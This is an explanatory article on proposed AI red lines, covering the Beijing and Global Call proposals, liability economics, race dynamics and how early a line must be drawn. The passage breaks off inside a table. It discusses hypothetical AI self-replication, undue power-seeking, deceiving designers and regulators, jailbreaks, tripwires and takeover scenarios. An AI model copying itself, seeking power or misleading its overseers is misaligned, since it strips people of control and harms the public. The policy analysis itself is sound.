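# AI red lines: why they are proposed and the case for setting them before catastrophic harm

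## What a red line for AI is

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a ban, set in advance, on certain behavior by AI systems or uses of them. It is meant to hold even when crossing it would bring benefits, however large. Scientists, campaigners, companies and governments have all proposed such lines. A common one is that no AI system may copy itself without human approval.

An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could have ordinary reasons to copy itself, such as finishing a job sooner or keeping a service running when a server fails. Most rules let someone weigh benefits like these against the danger, but a red line doesn't, because the people who drew it did the weighing beforehand for every case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula. Let V(s, a) equal 1 when action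 *a* in situation *s* would be a serious violation, and 0 when it would not. Whenever V(s, a) = 1, the part of the system that carries out actions must set E(a) = 0, which means that it does not act, however useful the action would be.

A red line also includes a response to its being crossed, without which it would be only a strongly worded principle. In 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) recommended red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all copies (reprinted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

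### Lines on uses and lines on behaviour

Some red lines restrict how people use AI, and others restrict how AI systems are designed to behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives examples of each. A use line forbids an application even though the system could technically perform it, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, generating child sexual abuse material, or impersonating a real person. A behaviour line forbids the system from doing something even when a user tells it to. For example, an agent must not track the neighbours' movements for a user who wants better home security. It must also refuse to help with a biological weapon, even when the user tries to trick it past its safeguards, and it must never claim to be human.

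Use lines and behaviour lines can both cover surveillance and impersonation, but they differ in who has to act and when. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (March 2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other members of a council on AI explain how this affects enforcement. Use lines work like other laws on human conduct, mostly through penalties after a violation (ex post). Behaviour lines can also work through requirements that developers must meet before release (ex ante), as aircraft makers must.

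The division between uses and behaviours is harder to apply in law, because legislatures regulate the conduct of people and companies, not of models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* because nearly every prohibition would have fallen into one category. They sorted prohibitions by target instead, and counted 90 on a use, 24 on a capability (what a system can do, whoever uses it) and 13 on an outcome. A red line on behaviour therefore becomes a duty on the developer when it is made law, and someone still has to decide whether the developer must prevent the act or remove the ability.

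Existing proposals differ on whether a red line should forbid an act or an ability. The World Economic Forum list says AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote that no system should be *able* to copy itself without approval. A model that copies itself in a sealed laboratory test, on the testers' instructions, has not crossed the World Economic Forum's line but has arguably crossed the Beijing one.

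### Regulations, thresholds and tripwires

Ordinary regulation manages a risk by permitting an activity under conditions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces red lines to a different tradition, the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, in which states treated some risks as intolerable in any amount. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It allows providers to sell a "high-risk" system if they meet a set of duties, and it bans practices in its "unacceptable risk" tier. The contrast is still a matter of degree, because about 90 percent of the EU prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are conditional rather than absolute.

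A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a developer must apply stated safeguards or halt. AI companies have written such thresholds into their own safety policies. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites OpenAI's rule for models with critical cyber-offence ability, which is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A developer can therefore continue past a threshold once it meets the conditions, whereas no condition permits crossing a red line in the strict sense. People still often use the two terms interchangeably, and a threshold can help enforce a red line by showing when a system has come close to it.

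A tripwire serves a similar purpose. It is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that triggers an agreed response, and it need not be harmful in itself. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records a closed session of 76 experts on red lines at the Athens Roundtable, a policy meeting held in London in December 2025. Some of them proposed that reaching a given capability milestone should automatically bring in stricter limits, before a wider loss of control (a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down a system) could develop. Incidents and near-misses could also serve as early warnings that a line is near, according to the same report. Two months later, Russell told a Paris conference that AI systems' behaviour and test results were already "flashing warning signals" that should move policymakers, as The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing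 warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reported. Such signals become tripwires only once people have decided in advance how to respond to them.

Self-copying can illustrate all four terms. The red line is that no AI system may copy itself without approval. A threshold might require stronger security for any model that completes most of the steps of copying itself in a test. A tripwire might stop a run as soon as an agent tries to open the file that holds its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An ordinary regulation might require the operator to log how many copies are running.

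### What makes a line usable

Red lines forbid specific acts instead of requiring in general that AI be safe. Russell argued, as China Daily reported in January 2025, that a general-purpose system can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to write down what safety means. Listing a few things that nobody wants is much easier.

In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and the other council members asked for three properties in such a list:

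- Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and plainly offends against social norms.
- Universality: the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

They added that compliance should be hard enough to advance safety engineering, so a simple output filter would not be enough. They then assessed nine candidate lines against these properties, without recommending that any become law: self-replication, breaking into computer systems, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physical attacks on humans, impersonating a human, defamation, unauthorised surveillance, disclosing private information, and discrimination. Defamation and discrimination do badly on universality because the law on each varies by country. The properties can also conflict, as they do for weapons advice, one of the most important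 cases. Hardly anyone disputes that helping to build a biological weapon is unacceptable, but whether a given answer counts as help depends on what the user intends and already knows. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that "meaningful uplift", the usual term for such help, identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

The OECD.AI essay offers a method for making a vague line testable. Policymakers, regulators and experts first describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable, and then behaviour that is definitely not. They work through cases in the grey zone between the two, assigning each to one side or the other, until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Developers must then show that their systems stay on the acceptable side, or redesign them.

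The hard case in the essay is "power-seeking", in which an AI system unduly increases its power and influence. A persuasive reply to a question exercises a little influence, and an agent that requests more computing power to finish its user's harmless task has, in a sense, sought power. The essay tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is better, but it depends on the word "substantially", and an agent that installs useful software with permission might still meet the definition, so the fallback is a list of special cases.

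*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that lists of forbidden outputs can never be complete. A rule against instructions for making illegal drugs, for example, has to cover endless combinations of substance, phrasing and context, and new entries are added only after someone has discovered the dangerous output. The paper instead proposes defining red lines by how a system ranks priorities in its reasoning. That would shorten the list but require a reliable way to measure a model's priorities. The objection partly undermines Russell's argument, because a short list of forbidden acts is easy to write, but each entry can still expand into a very long list.

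The line is easier to draw for self-replication, because copying involves identifiable actions and results. An engineer may start a second copy of a model on the company's own server, but an agent that moves its weights to a machine outside its operators' control and runs them there has crossed the line. Some cases are unclear, such as an agent that has standing permission to launch helpers and launches copies of itself. Deciding what counts as approval would settle most of these.

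The line is clear for copying, but many versions also cover a system improving itself, which is harder to define. The Athens participants noted that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, and that the process is continuous, so any cut-off will look arbitrary. An AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it, in this case a runaway cycle of self-improvement. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with whether such a cycle has begun.

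Governments that have tried to write rules against loss of control have not yet settled on a common wording. Schwab and colleagues found four different versions. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving humans. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice requires developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. The four share no threshold or trigger, so a developer could comply with one and breach another.

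### The Beijing statement

The scientists of the IDAIS series produced the first of the two main proposals in March 2024. Signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, along with Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. They put forward five lines and called the list incomplete:

- A system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
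- A system must not act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- A system must not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- A system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other lines.

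All five are behaviour lines. The one on deception protects the rest, since a clean test result is worthless if the system can fool its testers. What counts as a crossing depends largely on the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which the signatories left undefined, but they asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a crossing. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to supply rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules up to standard.

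On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI.

### The Global Call

The second proposal came from a much wider group and is deliberately less specific. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported that more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations had signed by then. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, and have them in operation with robust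 enforcement, by the end of 2026. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that the UN chief made that appeal in late November 2026, five weeks before the deadline.

The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Their examples on the side of uses are:

- giving AI authority over nuclear launches
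- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pass as human without disclosure
- sexual abuse material and hidden or manipulative interactions with children
- superhuman persuasion aimed at large populations

Proposed red lines on AI behaviour would prohibit uncontrolled cyber-offensive agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication, and any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

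The Global Call for AI Red Lines endorses none of these. Its organisers leave the choice and wording of the lines to talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably explains some of the coalition's breadth, since a former president and an OpenAI co-founder can both sign without agreeing on what an AI agent may do. It also means that the text contains no lines that anyone could verify yet, although it calls for "clear and verifiable" ones. The examples still need much drafting. The one on persuasion is listed as a use, but it applies only to systems whose ability "demonstrably" exceeds that of human experts, so it needs a capability threshold before it can work.

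### The case for drawing lines early

Proponents give three arguments for setting such lines before a catastrophe. First, a catastrophe may be impossible to repair or punish afterward. Fines, lawsuits and prison sentences deter a developer only if someone can still impose them, and after an irreversible loss of control nobody may be able to. Second, the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a disaster, may come well before the disaster itself, so a line drawn at the first visible harm could be too late. Third, a government or company can use a public line to show rivals and allies what it will refuse to do and what it will answer with force or sanctions, which may let each of them hold back without fearing that the others will not. Any of these arguments can fail while the others hold. For example, a harm may be irreparable but too ill-defined for a usable line, and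 even a clear line will not change people's plans if they doubt that the response will follow.

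## Why forbid in advance instead of punishing afterwards

Accident law relies mostly on ex post liability, which lets people act and can make them pay for any harm afterwards. Drivers don't need permission for each journey, but they must compensate anyone they injure through carelessness, which gives them a reason to take care. An ex ante rule sets a requirement that people must meet before they act, such as passing a driving test. A red line is the strictest kind of ex ante rule, since no test or licence allows anyone to cross it.

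In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell argues that the choice between regulating a risk in advance and imposing liability after harm depends on whether the people running the risk know more about it than the government does, whether they could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to administer.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

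A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the problem in two formulas. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

A firm that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something else:

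x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

A firm can't lose more than it owns, so harm beyond the value of its assets costs it nothing extra. It also pays nothing if no one sues after an accident. Unless a lawsuit is certain and the firm could pay in full, it expects to pay less than the harm it would cause, so it takes too little care.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $10 billion and its system could cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion. A safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent would be worth $10 billion to society (1 percent of $1,000 billion) but only $100 million to the firm (1 percent of the $10 billion it could lose). The firm would turn down the safeguard at any price between those two figures, although society would gain from it. If victims have only an even chance of bringing a suit, the safeguard is worth just $50 million to the firm.

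Victims may fail to sue because they can't trace the harm to its source, or because it is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Shavell had pollution and disease in mind, but a cyberattack by an AI agent of unknown origin would raise the same difficulty. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* raises a case Shavell did not discuss, an irreversible loss of control that no penalty can deter. In the formula, q is then zero, so the firm's expected penalty is zero however rich it is. The developer's owners and staff would still have reasons to avoid the disaster, because they would suffer in it too, but they would weigh only their own share of the loss.

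Injurers who can't pay for the harm they cause are an old problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Small AI companies are already in this position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal advice, have possible liabilities far exceeding their funds, and often limit their liability by contract. The largest AI developers are much richer than Shavell's utility, and some belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion. But much of that value is expected future profit, which could vanish after a disaster, when victims would be seeking compensation.

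### Repairing liability

A negligence rule can close some of the gap without a ban. Under such a rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so taking care removes the whole penalty instead of just making it less likely. In the example, a firm that skips the safeguard faces an expected penalty of $200 million (2 percent of $10 billion). If the courts treat the safeguard as proper care, the firm will buy it at any price up to $200 million, which is more than the earlier limit of $100 million but still far below $10 billion.

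Insurance could in principle close the rest of the gap, because an insurer that must pay for the full harm has reason to insist on precautions. But the firm has little reason to buy full cover. In the example, 99 percent of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would never have borne. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) therefore proposes compulsory insurance for the leading AI developers, limited to catastrophic risks and ideally provided by a specialised insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that, as a preliminary step, the US government could require insurers to price the worst AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks.

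Compulsory insurance would probably make AI developers more careful about large but survivable disasters. It has the same two limits as liability, but they apply at a larger scale of harm. An insurer can also run out of money, and a policy is worthless after a catastrophe that leaves no one to make a claim.

### What liability does better

A drawback of a uniform rule is that it treats different risks alike. In a numerical example from Shavell's 1983 model, an accident could cost from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on who causes it. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range. The best single rule requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer half and too little for the rest.

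Shavell then compared this rule with liability under three sets of conditions:

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best minimum standard if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Rule | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, the best policy combines a fairly low minimum for everyone with the threat of lawsuits, which leads the more dangerous parties to do more. In the bottom row, liability adds nothing to the rule, even though a party there would be able to pay 60 percent of the worst possible harm. The AI developer in the earlier example would be able to pay only 1 percent.

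Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors must check everyone. Lawsuits are still expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks liability is reasonably well suited to many harms from products such as consumer robots and self-driving cars, but is a weak way to govern the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

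The harder issue for proponents of red lines is that AI developers know more about their models than any regulator, which in Shavell's framework counts in favour of liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance rules can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system, so lawmakers should pay more attention to remedies after the fact. This is a good reason not to rely on red lines alone, but a weaker reason to have none, since lawmakers can forbid a few harms they have already identified without foreseeing every other one. Liability can cover the rest, and as Shavell noted, complying with a regulation does not generally protect a firm from being sued.

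### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Liability also assumes that someone can repair the harm afterwards, or at least compensate for it with money. In their 1974 paper "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility", the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the irreversible development of natural areas. They showed that when an action can't be undone and better information is coming, keeping the option open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Comparing the expected costs and benefits of acting now leaves this value out.

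Suppose a developer can publish the weights of a new model this year or next. Publishing can't be undone, because other people will keep copies. A safe model brings benefits of 10 each year it is public. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it still brings benefits of 10 in its first year but does harm of 120 in year two. Tests will settle whether the model is safe at the end of year one.

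- If the developer publishes now, the first year brings 10 and the second an expected −3 (90 percent of 10, minus 10 percent of 120). The total is 7.
- If the developer waits, the first year brings nothing. In the second, it publishes only if the tests go well, which is worth 9 (90 percent of 10).
- If publication were reversible, the developer could publish now and withdraw the model after a bad result. That would be worth 19.

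A planner who forgot about the tests would publish now, because a value of 7 is better than nothing. But waiting for the test results is worth 9. Waiting is better only because publication cannot be undone. If the developer could withdraw the model, publishing immediately would be the best choice by a wide margin.

The result depends on the tests being informative. If they would reveal nothing, waiting is worth zero and the developer should publish now. It should also publish now if the first year's benefit is more than 12, for example because the model would save many lives that year. And if a rival will publish a similar model anyway, waiting may prevent none of the harm.

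Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports a ban only until the evidence arrives. Some proposed red lines work this way. The Beijing scientists would forbid a system to improve itself unless humans approve and assist, so people could relax the restriction case by case as they learned more. For a line with no such exception, such as one against helping to build biological weapons, proponents must instead argue that no test result would make the act acceptable.

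### Why a fixed line may work better in a race

Competition gives developers a further reason to take too little care. The OECD.AI essay calls this a "race to the bottom", and Trout lists an "existential" race for market share among the pressures on AI companies.

In a simple model, two labs share a market worth 10. Each can cross the line into a dangerous practice, such as letting its AI system improve itself unsupervised, or hold back. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one crosses, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each crossing also adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each lab 20, so it lowers each lab's expected payoff by 2.

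| | Lab B holds back | Lab B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **Lab A crosses** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Lab A does better by crossing the red line, whatever Lab B does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B crosses. The same is true for B, so both cross and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had held back. This can happen even if neither lab is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

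A shared rule with a penalty changes the outcome. Crossing the line always gains a lab exactly 1, so a penalty above 1 that is certain to be imposed makes holding back the better choice, and both labs end up better off by 4 than without the rule. The penalty is for crossing the line, whether or not a disaster follows, so a regulator can collect it while the lab is still solvent and the courts are still open, which avoids the main weakness of liability. The labs must also believe that the regulator will impose the penalty.

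The rule does not always help every player. Suppose Lab B is so far behind that it would get a payoff of only 1 from the market if both labs held back. If crossing the line would let it catch up, it would also get 1 from the race, so it would gain nothing from the rule and might demand something in return for accepting it. Similarly, countries that are behind in AI may see an international red line as a way to keep them behind.

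Compliance with a flat ban is easier to check than compliance with a softer rule that lets labs cross a red line whenever the expected benefits exceed the risks. Under the softer rule, each lab would weigh these itself and would profit from a low estimate of the risk. An inspector can check whether a lab ran an unsupervised self-improvement experiment much more easily than whether it estimated the danger honestly.

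Honest labs would also make mistakes. If ten labs independently judge a dangerous experiment and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 percent. The most optimistic lab in effect decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Trout discusses this problem and adds that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. A fixed line takes the decision away from all ten labs, but it also stops experiments that would have been safe.

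### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary lawsuit, the victim has to show that the defendant caused the harm and often that the defendant was careless. The Beijing scientists and other proponents of behaviour lines would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. The OECD.AI essay takes nuclear power as its model. Operators have to prove that failure is extremely unlikely before they may run a plant, and regulators set that requirement even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that meets it. In aviation, certification guidance for large airliners asks manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

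Could any AI developer meet a standard like that? The essay's answer, for systems built on large language models, is "probably they cannot."

Testing alone would be a very slow way to show that a system fails less than once per billion hours. To be 95 percent confident of that, a developer would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. AI systems have an advantage over aircraft here, because a developer could run 100,000 copies at once and finish in under three and a half years. But the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test. The OECD.AI essay points out that people deliberately search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A model might refuse a billion ordinary requests for help with a weapon and then comply with a phrasing that someone spent a month looking for.

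Aircraft makers, who don't fly for three billion hours either, calculate the risk from the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This method is hard to apply to AI because two instances of the same model share the same weaknesses, and a prompt that gets past one will often get past the other. Engineers also can't yet explain a language model's behaviour from its components well enough to support such a calculation. The essay suggests that a full analysis would probably be unfavourable anyway, because models learn largely by imitating human text, and humans do many of the things that red lines forbid.

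Developers could meet the burden of proof for some red lines. A small model that fails at the first step of copying itself is safe in that respect, and a model on a computer with no network connection has nowhere to send its weights. These proofs depend on what the system cannot do, so they get harder as models become more capable and companies give them more access. No developer can now show, with anything like the confidence found in aviation, that a powerful general-purpose model open to the public will never help with a weapon.

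Strictly applying the burden of proof would keep the most capable models off the market until someone found a better way to build them. The OECD.AI essay accepts this, arguing that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can achieve. Critics can fairly call this a moratorium on frontier AI and say that its supporters should defend it as one.

A more modest approach is to regulate what developers do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how developers build and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor could confirm, for instance, that a company ran the required tests and kept its model off the internet. Developers could comply with such rules today, but compliance would not prove that the system will not cross a red line.

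### The benefits a ban gives up

Because a red line applies regardless of benefits, it can block acts that are well worth the risk. Suppose an experiment would bring $50 billion in benefits, with a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is only $1 million, but a red line that covers the experiment would still forbid it. Such a ban makes sense if almost every act it covers does more harm than good, or if nobody can reliably pick out the exceptions.

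Governments have misjudged the need to restrict a technology in advance before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss the American restrictions on encryption. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals communicate in secret, so they limited its export, proposed that the government always be able to read encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

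Proponents reply that their lines are much narrower. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of the civil society group AI4NGO says the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, and that clear limits can build the public trust that innovation needs. The reply is convincing for some lines but less so for self-improvement. Very little of AI's value depends on helping people make nerve gas or on systems copying themselves without permission, but AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress in medicine and much else. The Beijing wording would forbid only unsupervised self-improvement, but human approval takes time, and the delay would hold back more progress as the systems got faster.

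Clear rules can also encourage useful activity. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) shows that when courts make mistakes, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits discourages firms from entering a market or innovating, and that safety standards set in advance can reduce this risk. Case-by-case government action creates similar uncertainty. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes from the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little warning. With a published line, developers would at least know beforehand what to avoid.

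### Resilience instead of prohibition

Another group of critics accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks prohibition is the wrong main defence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They favour a broad mix of defences centred on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, which they call the most neglected part of the mix today. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn against making the status quo a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

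In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay mainly about people misusing AI, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a ban would fail quickly if it depended on keeping a capability out of people's hands. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but partly worked, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material, its basic techniques are public, and they put the best models at most a few months ahead of those anyone can obtain. One breakthrough in cheap training could defeat such a ban altogether.

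Resilience measures work regardless of who has the model. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, defenders responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the steps that follow the AI's advice. An attacker still has to buy materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work equally well against an attacker who never used AI.

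The two authors concede that early internet attacks badly upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that government intervention might have reduced the damage. They also think restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has since committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. If dangerous capabilities are months away but resilience will take years to build, even a red line that holds only briefly could be worth having.

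The deeper disagreement is over whether any AI disaster would be beyond recovery. The internet worms cost billions of dollars, but defenders survived each attack and learned from it. Resilience depends on having that chance to recover and learn, which might not exist after an engineered pandemic that killed much of the population or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. People who think such outcomes are realistic will want to forbid the acts that lead to them, even if the ban has serious drawbacks. Those who think the outcomes are remote will see a ban with large and certain drawbacks that prevents only a speculative harm, and will prefer to spend the effort on hospitals and power grids.

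The choice also depends on how much a red line would restrict defenders. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, rejects their view of AI as a mere tool but suggests that their policy conclusions may still be right, because a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. A line against unauthorised self-copying would take almost nothing away from defenders. The Beijing line on cyberattacks could restrict them a lot, because a bank would want to use a system that can break into its network on its own to find the holes before attackers do.

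## The point of no return, and how early a line must be drawn

Liability and resilience both rely on people's ability to respond after something goes wrong. Past the point of no return, people can't do that, even if the harm is still years away. A loaded oil tanker needs several kilometres to stop, so a captain who first sees the rocks from a few hundred metres away may be unable to avoid them, even though the ship is still undamaged.

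Parts of the climate work the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 3 Tim Lenton on Climate Tipping Points*, Lenton explains that people could trigger irreversible melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and may already have, without seeing it collapse, because ice sheets respond so slowly.

### Losing influence over the outcome

For AI, Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives three examples:

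- A developer keeps a superhuman AI system sealed off from the world, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Rivals will soon release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing their development becomes politically impossible, while safety research falls behind.
- AI persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

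In each of these examples, people pass the point of no return when they lose the ability to change course, while AI systems still hold no political power. A takeover might follow only years later. Kokotajlo quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" instead of the time of the disaster.

Ord also distinguishes the size of a disaster from its permanence. According to *The Precipice*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. The last two leave survivors. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, also titled *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without causing civilisation to collapse.

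Zeng, Guan and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They rate a disaster by the share of humanity it affects, how badly it affects them, and its "persistency", the time people need to return to normal. A loss of control over AI might kill nobody at first and still be permanent, so a red line that depended on a death toll could miss it.

The timing of the point of no return also depends on what people can do. A government that can switch off a data centre within a day has more time than one that needs a year of court hearings to do so, even if both face the same AI system. People can therefore postpone the point of no return by preparing for it.

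### Where the danger begins

The point of no return is much harder to locate than to define. In 2022, people in online debates about AI risk were already asking what a worldwide ban on building "dangerous AI" should forbid. A system could be dangerous without reaching human-level general intelligence, which looks like a natural cut-off. One with superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion might manipulate governments into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise a cat in a photograph.

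The law would also have to specify whether a system's classification depends on its surroundings. Someone could connect an isolated model to the internet, by accident or on purpose, without changing the model. A cautious law would classify the model by what it could do once connected, and treat the isolation as a safeguard that might fail.

In November 2025, an organiser of the Global Call for AI Red Lines raised the further difficulty that the point of no return might pass without anyone noticing. AI may progress from current systems to superintelligence without a sudden jump or a major accident to alarm people. Each new model would seem only slightly more dangerous than the last. If people can't tell when they are reaching the point of no return, they can't rely on stopping there, so a useful red line has to come earlier.

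Nobody knows whether AI will develop like this. A serious but survivable accident could give everyone a clear warning. But a policy that relies on such a warning fails completely if none comes, whereas drawing a line early, if it proves unnecessary, means some delayed benefits and some lost credibility.

People can get used to danger if they compare each new model only with those already available. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a slippery slope, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them. If a rule lets each release be 10 percent riskier than the one before, the risk can almost double in seven releases without any developer breaking the rule. A fixed red line prevents this by holding every release to the same limit.

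### How large the margin has to be

A simple model gives a rough idea of how far ahead of the point of no return the line should be. Suppose AI capability doubles every T months. People need L months to detect that a system has crossed the line, decide what to do and do it. Capability keeps growing in the meantime, so it doubles L/T times before the response takes effect. If D is the level of capability at the point of no return, the line R must be at least that many doublings below it:

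R ≤ D / 2^(L/T)

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose we measure capability by the longest task an AI system can complete on its own, in hours of skilled human work. Suppose also that D is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that the response takes 12 months. If capability doubles every four months, it will double three times during the response, so the line must be at 20 hours (160 divided by 8). If it doubles every two months, it will double six times, so the line must be at 2.5 hours (160 divided by 64).

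The value of D is a guess. If the true danger level could be as low as a quarter of D, the line must also be four times lower, which adds two doublings to the margin.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
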